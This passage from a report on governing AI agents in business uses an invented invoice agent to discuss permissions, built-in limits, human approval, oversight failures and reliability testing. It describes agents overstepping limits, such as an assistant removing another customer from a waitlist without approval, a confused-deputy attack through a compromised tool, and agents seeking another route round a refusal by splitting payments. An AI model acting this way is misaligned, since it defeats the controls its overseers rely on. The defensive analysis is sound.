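Dayos, which sells the platform the agent runs on, supplied this account to IMDA. The account contains no error rates, so it doesn't show that the tickets are in the right tiers. The tier for password resets is doubtful. A password is easy to reset again, but if the first request came from an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the employee to confirm the request doesn't help, because the impostor would give the confirmation.

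Reversibility also depends on who bears the consequences. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. Someone scoring "book a class" beforehand would probably have called it reversible, because people can cancel bookings.

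Companies already set limits like these for staff. Shariff cites a model policy in which a treasurer pays invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. The invoice agent's actions could be tiered in a similar way, supposing that 2,000 of its 40,000 monthly invoices are for more than £10,000:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Can a person check first? | Authority |
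|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order and delivery | A delay, or a wrong payment later | Yes, until the money leaves | Not for all 40,000 | The agent acts alone |
| Pay up to £10,000 | Small, unless it happens repeatedly | Sometimes | Not for 38,000 | The agent pays alone, but only to an account on file and within a cap on total payments |
| Pay more than £10,000 | Large | Sometimes | Yes, for 2,000 | The agent prepares the payment and a clerk approves it |
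| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment may go astray | The record, but perhaps not the payments | Yes, for about 400 | The agent has no tool for this; a clerk phones the supplier and makes the change |

Small payments are the hardest to classify. Each puts little money at risk, but the company may never recover it, and checking every payment would take too long. Dayos doesn't explain how to combine conflicting answers. An action isn't safe just because it can't be reviewed, so the company needs limits that work without a reviewer, or it shouldn't let the agent take the action.

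The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the invoice agent would match invoices but make no payments, which is a sensible starting point. A company that has tested its limits on the agent can reasonably argue for allowing small payments too, but it should recognise that this goes beyond what six security agencies recommend.

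### Identity and permissions

Each agent needs its own identity, so that other systems can recognise it and the company can withdraw its access without affecting anyone else. IMDA recommends recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. It also advises that permissions should expire, that agents should not pass them on, and that no one should grant an agent more access than they have themselves.

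That last rule sets the maximum authority an agent can have, and most agents should have far less. Amazon's Kiro reportedly inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which would have satisfied the rule. The principle of least privilege is stricter and gives an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read warehouse records but never to edit them, even if the finance director can do both.

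The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with an imagined procurement agent. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker can now use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful system to act for them.

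Narrower access would have limited the damage, and so would checking permissions every time the agent uses them. If the invoice agent's authority to pay is checked only when the agent starts, and the finance director withdraws that authority at noon, the agent can keep paying until someone restarts it. The agencies also say that agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

The technical standards for setting and limiting an agent's authority are unfinished, so a company buying an identity system now should expect to replace parts of it. Most access systems assume one user with fixed permissions, which fits poorly when an agent works for several people or starts other agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, sets out NIST's early thinking. It drew more than 600 formal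 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

### Limits and instructions

A limit such as "never pay more than £10,000 without approval" can be written in the agent's instructions or enforced by the payment system. If an agent handled 2,000 payments above this limit each month and followed the instruction 99.9% of the time, it would still make about two without approval. The payment system would block both. It would also block unapproved payments above the limit if an attacker persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

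IMDA therefore prefers built-in limits, especially for riskier actions. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent sees reference codes instead of salaries and bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing that data. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology and supplied the account, but any company could set a similar monthly cap without special hardware.

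Where a limit is enforced also matters. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run code could, in principle, bypass checks that run inside its own program. The invoice agent does not need to run code, so the simplest protection is to withhold that ability.

Instructions remain useful where nobody can write an exact rule, for example on how to word a query to a supplier. They also mean the agent runs into its limits less often. IMDA accepts that a second model may be a better check than a fixed rule for harm that takes many forms, such as abusive language.

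### When a permission depends on earlier actions

Ordinary access controls judge each action separately. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this misses many of the violations companies care about, because those violations arise from a sequence of actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but if it reads the database and then sends an email, it may be leaking customer data.

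Their solution is to check each proposed action against the agent's path, meaning everything it has done so far in the task. A rule takes the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action and a shared record of what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent, then allows the action, pauses it (perhaps for a person's approval) or blocks it.

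Suppose the invoice agent receives an £18,000 invoice and pays it in two instalments of £9,000. Each payment is below the £10,000 threshold, so a rule that checks each payment separately allows both. A path rule adds up what the agent has already paid against the same purchase order and holds the second payment for a clerk. If a different copy of the agent handles the second payment, the rule also needs the shared record.

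The cap on total payments works the same way. Suppose the agent's unapproved payments normally come to £2 million a day, or about £62,500 every 15 minutes, and the board in this example has decided that no single failure may cost more than £500,000. The payment system could refuse any payment that would take the total above £250,000 in any 15 minutes. If staff then need 15 minutes to notice a fault and another 15 to stop the agent, at most £500,000 can leave. The cap is four times the normal flow, so it would rarely delay a genuine payment, but it would not stop a slow fraud that stays below it.

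Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules by calculating the probability that an action breaks at least one of them, which for n rules is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They acknowledge that this can block harmless work. With 20 rules that each give a 5% probability, the combined probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The formula also treats the rules as independent, and nobody yet has enough data to show that a score of 5% means one violation in 20. Most of the useful rules, such as the one about split payments, avoid these problems because they give a plain yes or no.

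The paper reports no experiments, and at least two of its authors belong to Kyvvu, a company developing such a policy engine. The argument about sequences doesn't depend on their product, though, because a company could write the split-payment rule into its existing payment software.

### Agents from vendors

A company may acquire agents without deciding to. For example, a vendor adds an agent to accounting software the company already uses, and an employee switches it on. Nobody reviews the agent because the company made no new purchase. The safest default is to keep such features off until they have an owner and an entry in the register.

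MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines vendors' agents to the software they came with. According to IMDA, MSD reasons that a vendor will have tested an agent within its own product, but perhaps not across several companies' systems. Confinement doesn't limit what an agent does inside the product, so an agent confined to an accounting package may still be able to pay suppliers.

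Buyers usually see less of a vendor's agent than of one they built. Kaptein and colleagues note that some vendors provide logs but no way to intercept an action, so the customer can discover a violation only afterwards. Before a vendor's agent touches anything important, the company should get:

- a written account of what the agent can do and where its data goes
- a separate identity for each agent, with access keys that the company can restrict and revoke
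- a log of every tool call
- a way to block an action before it happens, or at least to switch off the tools that carry the most risk
- a list of the outside components in the product
- advance notice of changes to the model, prompts or tools, and a way to return to the previous version

The first three features come from IMDA, which advises buyers who can't get such features to look for another vendor or give the agent a smaller job. A small customer may be unable to change a large vendor's terms, but it can still refuse to connect the agent to its bank account.

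### Releasing the agent in stages

An agent can start with less authority than it will eventually have. Bain describes a sequence that starts with synthetic data, then has the agent work alongside people, then moves to a small group before wider use. The invoice agent might first process made-up invoices without being connected to the bank. Next it would propose payments while clerks still made them. It could then pay sums below £500 to 20 long-standing suppliers, and later take on the rest. The company should set the pass mark for each stage in advance, because a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The company should also be willing to move the agent back a stage.

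IMDA's account of GovTech's phased release shows that an organisation can adjust controls as it introduces agents. GovTech began with the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot and added Claude Code in April 2026. Developers found the constant requests for approval tiring, so GovTech let them run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where the agent could run some commands without asking. GovTech also simplified its system for connecting to approved tools, which had required a complicated set-up on each developer's machine. The first approved connection is to the design tool Figma, and others such as GitLab will follow.

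Sandboxing replaced some approvals with a built-in limit, which made the agents both quicker to use and less dependent on tired reviewers.

### Reviewing changes

A company approves a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and permissions. If any of them changes, the approval may no longer apply. IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for a review: technical changes, changes in the business environment, worse performance and new regulation. For the invoice agent, these might be a new model, the purchase of a subsidiary whose suppliers invoice in another language, a rise in wrong payments, and a new rule on how quickly to pay small suppliers.

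A new tool needs as full a review as a new model because it gives the agent more actions it can take. After either change, the agent should probably work alongside the clerks for another period. Prompt changes usually need less review, but a small edit can matter a great deal. If someone changes "refer any mismatch" to "refer any significant mismatch", the agent now has to decide whether two missing chairs are significant. A company could require a full review for any edit to the sentences about when to pay and when to refer, and a lighter review for other edits.

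*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) applies a method from software engineering to AI agents. Each prompt, model, tool and skill has its own version number, and an approved set of versions forms a baseline. When one item changes, software traces which others depend on it. Quessada-Vial, who works at PwC, built such a system and tested it with three popular agent frameworks, but did not measure whether it prevents failures.

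Kaptein and colleagues would also compute a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition each time a task starts and compare it with the registered one. If the two differed, the agent would stop until someone had registered the new version. This would catch an engineer's unrecorded edit. If a vendor replaced the model but kept its name, the company's definition would not change and the check would miss the replacement, so the contract needs to cover that case.

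### Retiring the agent

The Digital Transformation Agency warns that when an organisation is slow to retire an agent, access can linger and unintended activity can follow. The agency's *Decommission* sets out steps for shutting down the agent's processes, dealing with its data and memory, and removing or reusing its tools, logs and other resources.

When a company retires its invoice agent, it should first revoke the agent's payment credentials, because the other steps can wait a day. Staff then take over unfinished invoices and check whether any other agent relied on the retired agent's output. The company should keep the traces and the register entry, marked as retired, because a supplier may dispute a payment months later.

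### What limits cost, and when fixed software is better

An agent with no permissions would be the safest, but it would be useless. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, accepts more risk to get more value. It gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that an upgrade clashes with a marketing event. Its first agent for outsiders gets only a selected set of data, and employees check incoming messages before the agent reads them. Least privilege would prevent the internal agents from finding some useful connections, but a company with more sensitive records would risk more by giving its agents the same access.

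The cost of some limits is easy to estimate. At two minutes each, approving 2,000 large payments takes about 67 hours a month, or £1,700 at £25 an hour. If the invented company lowered the threshold to £1,000 and 12,000 payments needed approval, the work would take 400 hours and cost £10,000. The extra £8,300 is about twice the £4,100 the company lost to wrong payments in March, so the change would not pay for itself even if the clerks caught every error. More invoices would also wait overnight for a signature. The cap on total payments, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run once built and protects better against a very large loss.

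Sometimes the simplest limit is not to use an agent. Ordinary software is the better choice when the data arrives in a fixed format and someone can write down the complete rule, such as "pay if the invoice, order and delivery record agree". If suppliers send their invoices as structured data, a conventional program can apply this rule to all 40,000 invoices and give the same answer every time, without acting on any instructions hidden in them. An agent is more useful for scanned letters, unfamiliar layouts and mismatches that need investigation.

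A company can combine fixed rules with some autonomy, as IMDA observes most business deployments already do. For invoices, the model would read the scanned document and pass on the quantities and prices. A conventional program would fetch the order and delivery records, compare all three and release the payment. The agent would investigate mismatches and have no payment tool. The model could still misread an invoice, but it could no longer mistake the warehouse's 38 chairs for 40, because the program would take that number directly from the database.

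## When does human oversight of an agent work?

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people approve, watch, stop or reverse what an agent does. It works when a person has enough time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. Many arrangements don't meet these conditions. For example, a clerk who has only a few seconds and a one-line description to approve a payment probably won't notice if it is wrong.

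### Four forms of oversight

People can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent while it works, review its work afterwards, or stop it and reverse what it did. Each form has its own requirements:

| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Enough for each decision, while the agent waits | The exact action, its effect and the rule it must satisfy | Knowing what a correct action looks like | To refuse or change the action, even if that delays the work |
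| Watching during the work | Continuous attention | Live activity, with unusual events highlighted | Noticing when normal work starts to go wrong | To interrupt without asking anyone |
| Review afterwards | Regular hours set aside for it | Full traces, and totals across many tasks | Finding patterns as well as single errors | To correct the result and have the agent changed |
| Stopping and reversing | Minutes | What the agent has done and what is unfinished | A practised procedure | To halt the agent and undo its actions |

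If the invented invoice agent refers only 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly invoices (10%) and clerks spend two minutes on each, their work falls from 1,333 hours to about 133, or most of one person's month. But the invoices it refers are the difficult ones. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, the clerks need 667 hours, the work of about four people. A company that budgets two minutes for every referral may leave its clerks too rushed to check them.

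Nobody could watch every invoice either. The agent processes one about every 16 seconds in working hours, so a person overseeing it would have to rely on totals and alerts.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is better for finding patterns than for finding rare errors. If 12 of 40,000 payments are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain no wrong payments about 89% of the time. The same reviewer could easily find out whether small suppliers wait longer than large ones, which nobody can tell from a single invoice.

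A completed bank transfer is hard to reverse, but the company can delay the agent's payments to leave time to cancel them. If the payments go out in one batch each evening, a clerk who finds a problem with one at three in the afternoon can still remove it from the batch.

### How well people check agents

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar effect, approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

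The argument that oversight policies expect too much of people is older than today's agents. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do the required checking. Green also found that the promise of human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, which helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Governments have not moved far in that direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

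The largest test of how people approve an agent's actions supports Green's first point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

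Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total caught to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, unless the people with the longest sessions were also the least careful. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still missed 11%, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

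What reviewers see also affects their decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless, but an earlier step had filled the file with raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

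| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

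Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the summary over the log is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, and the analysis was not preregistered. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the summary didn't help, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

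Better information is fairly cheap. If the fullest display added 17 seconds to each of the 4,000 referred invoices, the invented company would need about 19 more hours of staff time a month, which would cost about £470 at £25 an hour.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests when using the simplest display, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and participants differed, but how often unsafe requests appeared may also explain part of the gap. Half of the volunteers' decisions involved an unsafe request, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. An accounts department is more like Anthropic's test, because nearly all the payments a clerk sees are correct.

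### What people do in everyday use

People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

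Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. A high interruption rate therefore doesn't prove that users are catching dangerous actions.

The same research examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and could not see any review that the data did not record. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in highly complex ones.

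Of 290 reports about agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users had chosen because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems.

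### Asking less often and showing more

Users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't follow, according to a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Kaptein and colleagues suggest requiring approval only when a policy calls for it. They add that even a careful reviewer may be too late, because the agent may already have broken a rule before reaching the point of approval, or an attacker may have steered it there through a series of harmless-looking actions.

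IMDA recommends asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. It wants requests to be short and clear about the risk, and suggests that reviewers write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action. Its advice to avoid long logs seems to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' finding that volunteers did better with a log than with a short description. A company can keep requests short and still give reviewers the detail by putting the consequence at the top and linking to the records behind it.

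Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is one of IMDA's examples. It can read files without approval but needs it to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do, including any side effects. Approval for a command can last for a whole project, which saves time, but an early mistake may have lasting effects. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

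Another option is to approve a plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures suggest that people read plans, but don't prove that they spot more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and file edits usually get the most detailed displays, while most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. For the invoice agent, a clerk could approve the evening batch as a whole after seeing the total, the largest payments and anything unusual. The payment system would then have to reject any payment that wasn't in the approved batch.

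An agent's request for approval should go to someone who can judge it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates checking the code an agent produces from approving the actions it takes while producing it, and points out that developers now have to do both. In an accounts department, a clerk can tell whether a payment is correct but may not know whether the agent should get access to another database, so the security team should handle that request.

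### Measuring whether oversight works

A company can measure its reviewers' work by their override rate (the share of proposed actions they reject or change), their response times and whether they catch planted errors. In the invented company's March report, clerks rejected or changed 3% of proposed payments and took a median of 25 seconds to approve one.

Response times help a company decide where to look for problems. If 25 seconds is typical, the month's 2,000 approvals took about 14 hours instead of the expected 67, perhaps because clerks had stopped opening the delivery record. IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. If one clerk takes six seconds and the others take 30, the company should start with that clerk's approvals.

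The 3% override rate is harder to interpret. If 3% of the proposed payments were wrong and the clerks caught all of them, the rate would be 3%. It would also be 3% if 10% were wrong and the clerks caught only three in ten, but then 140 wrong payments out of 2,000 would have gone through. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be improving or the clerks may be getting tired.

The company can estimate what share of errors the clerks catch by planting some. Suppose the risk team adds 40 false payments to the clerks' queue during the month, and the payment system blocks any that they approve. The clerks catch 26, or 65%. With only 40 tests, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, but the test is enough to rule out a rate near 100%.

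The result also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong payments the clerks missed. They rejected or changed 60 real payments. If all 60 were wrong and the clerks catch 65% of errors, there were about 92 wrong payments and 32 got through. Yet the company found only 12 wrong payments that month. The planted errors may have been harder to spot than real ones, or the clerks may have rejected some good payments. Otherwise, the company's later checks are missing many wrong payments.

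It helps to break the result down by type of error. Suppose the clerks caught 19 of 20 wrong quantities but only 7 of 20 duplicate invoices. Their screen shows the order and the delivery record but not earlier payments, so they couldn't easily recognise a duplicate. Adding the payment history to the screen would probably help more than another training course.

Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when. If managers use the results to punish people, clerks may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. A clerk who rejected every payment would catch all 40 planted errors, so the company should also count how many correct payments its clerks reject. Some of the errors should appear late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer after many prompts. Checking 40 extra payments at two minutes each takes only 80 minutes.

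### Does Article 14 assume systems that people can stop?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". On automation bias, the article requires only that they be able to remain aware of it. An invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but companies can still check their own oversight against this list.

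Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, both of which are often difficult with agents. An emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has anticipated them, and restoring an earlier state works only if a safe one exists. A stop button would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. They also note that the Act requires deployers to assign competent overseers but doesn't clearly oblige them to set up the oversight measures the provider has specified.

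In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reacting to an agent's actions has limits. Checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and a harmful pattern across many actions may become visible only after the damage is done. They propose moving much of the human judgement to before and after the agent acts.

Before the agent starts, a responsible person writes down what it is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh up when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. This document is called a normative agenda. For as long as the agent is in use, the person keeps comparing its records with the agenda and revising the agenda.

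One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines is easy to justify, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. The leader would never have accepted that pattern, but had not written down that students matter. Similarly, a company that inspects the work of its invoice agent might find that small suppliers wait three days longer because their invoices have unusual layouts. It could then set a maximum wait and require the agent to pass any invoice that exceeds it to a clerk.

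Anticipatory oversight still includes approvals and stop buttons, because the agenda also defines when a person must step in. Baum and colleagues argue that this combination is compatible with Article 14. They also think the Act's general duties on deployers could require a company to write such an agenda. Gardhouse and colleagues read those duties more narrowly, so deployers can't yet be sure whether the Act requires one.

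The proposal has an obvious weakness, which Baum and colleagues call the illusion of control. A company could produce agendas and inspection records without changing what its agent does. They believe their framework makes this easier to detect but admit that it doesn't prevent it. Green's demand for evidence applies here too, because Baum and colleagues have not tested whether people write good agendas or notice bad patterns. In their account of responsibility, they also assume that one person is in charge, and they say applying it to an institution needs further work. A company would at least have to name that person, such as the finance director.

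Anticipatory oversight is most convincing where software enforces what people decided beforehand, as with a cap on payments. It is weaker where the agent has to weigh fairness against speed, because someone must still notice when it gets the balance wrong. The company could also test whether a reviewer would notice, by giving them invented records in which small suppliers wait too long. Baum and colleagues accept that some agents may not meet their conditions, and conclude that organisations should delay using those agents for high-risk work.

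### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be asleep, on holiday or busy with other requests. IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when it can't reach a supervisor or when no approval policy covers the action. If nobody answers the invoice agent's request, the payment should never go through, however long the wait. The request could go to a second clerk after four hours and to a manager after a day.

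Refusing can lead to late fees or to a supplier stopping deliveries. Occasionally, waiting is more dangerous than acting. If the agent finds signs that a fraudster has taken over a supplier's account, it could suspend payments to that supplier until a clerk responds, because the clerk can easily lift the suspension. The company should therefore choose the default separately for each type of action.

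A refusal must also cover other ways of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A hold on a payment should cover the whole invoice, so that the agent can't get round it by splitting the payment. Repeated refusals should be referred to a person. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking its user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress.

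Even a short absence can create a backlog. The 4,000 referred invoices come to about 182 a day, which take one clerk about six hours to review at two minutes each. If that clerk is away for two days and nobody fills in, about 364 invoices will be waiting. With only two spare hours a day, the clerk will need more than six working days to catch up, and will be tempted to approve invoices without reading them. The company needs a trained substitute, and it should decide in advance how long the queue can get before it brings in more staff or warns suppliers that payment will be late.

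## What can testing prove about an unpredictable system?

A single failed test run proves that an agent can fail in that way. Successful runs cannot prove that it will never fail, however many there are, but enough of them can show that failures are probably rarer than a stated rate. That conclusion holds only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and nobody changes the agent afterwards.

### Why the same invoice can get different results

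A language model writes its output in small pieces, normally picking each one partly at random from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, yet its output can still vary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still found that agents often failed to repeat their successes. Part of the reason is that computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two candidates are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

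A change to one word an agent generates can alter everything it does next. Suppose the invoice agent is checking the invoice for 40 chairs, of which 38 arrived. It finds a message promising the other two if it searches its records for "split shipment", but finds nothing if it searches for "missing items". The two runs could end in different payments for the same invoice.

### What to test

IMDA recommends testing single actions, whole workflows and groups of agents:

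| What to test | A test for the invented invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Does it pay the right amount to the right supplier? |
| Compliance with policy | Does it ask for a clerk's approval above £10,000? |
| Tool use | Does it look up the delivery before paying, using the correct order number? |
| Response to errors | Does it refer the invoice if the warehouse database doesn't respond? |
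| Whole workflow | Does a quantity misread at the start affect the payment at the end? |
| Agents together | If an attacker takes over the agent that reads invoices, does the agent that matches them pass on the false data? |

The test environment should behave like the real one without being able to do real damage. For the invoice agent, that means a simulated bank and copies of the order and warehouse databases.

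Testers also need to check what the agent changed, because neither its final message nor the absence of an error shows that the work is right. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline-booking agent whose policy violations produced no tool errors. A test of the invoice agent should compare the records before and after each run to confirm that the agent made the right payment and changed nothing else.

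A referral can be a correct result. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks the evidence to continue and hands the case to a person. But an agent that referred all 40,000 invoices would never make a wrong payment, so the testers should count unnecessary referrals separately.

### How many clean runs are enough?

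Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment with probability p on each invoice, and the test runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no wrong payment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments this would allow in 40,000 |
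|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |

A test with 300 clean runs can't rule out 400 wrong payments a month. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test is too small to show which. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6% of payments, or 630 wrong payments a month.

Teams often respond to a failure by fixing the agent and running the same cases again. If the agent then passes, that shows they fixed those cases, but it is weak evidence about invoices the agent hasn't seen. To use the 3/n rule again, the team needs new cases that nobody used while making the repair.

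### Why repeats count for less

Running the same scenario 20 times is easier than writing 20 scenarios, but the repeats aren't independent. An agent that reads a particular blurred scan correctly once will probably do so again. The correlation between runs of the same scenario, ρ, is 0 when repeats are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 when every repeat gives the same result. With m runs of each scenario, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

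Suppose a company runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. Its 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent runs. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2%, whereas 1,000 independent runs would have given 0.3%. For the invoice agent, that means up to 800 wrong payments a month rather than up to 120. Repeating the same 50 scenarios more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

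A test with no failures can't show how correlated its runs are, because every result is the same. The company has to take a figure from other tests, and 0.3 may be too low. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 runs, but its reported standard error is about what 610 independent runs would produce, which implies a correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for another model, Kimi-K3. With a correlation of 0.8, the company's 1,000 runs would be equivalent to only 62 independent runs, and the bound would rise to about 5%. These figures come from tasks that the models failed often, so the correlation for rare payment errors could be different.

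The 3/n rule is also only a rough guide when runs are correlated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a fuller method that tracks uncertainty through repeated attempts, tasks and scenarios.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated trials are the only way to find out whether an agent is consistent. Researchers use three measures: pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight attempts and a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% or nearly 100%, so a buyer should ask which measure the number refers to.

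The best measure depends on how people will use the agent. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works may care most about pass@k. The invoice agent gets one attempt at each payment, so pass@1, measured on a realistic mix of invoices, gives its error rate. Pass^k matters for situations that recur, such as a supplier sending the same form every month.

Two agents with the same average success rate can also behave differently. Suppose one fails on a random tenth of its attempts, while the other always handles 90% of invoice types correctly and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but over eight attempts the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second has 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the company can identify the difficult types and send them to clerks.

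### How reliable are current agents?

The test by Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, is the closest of the recent tests to office work. Its tasks cover retail, hospitality, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consultancy. A simulated user requests something, such as a refund, and the agent has to collect missing details, follow a written policy and update the right records. Software then checks the final state of the databases, and a run passes only if the agent has made every required change and no others.

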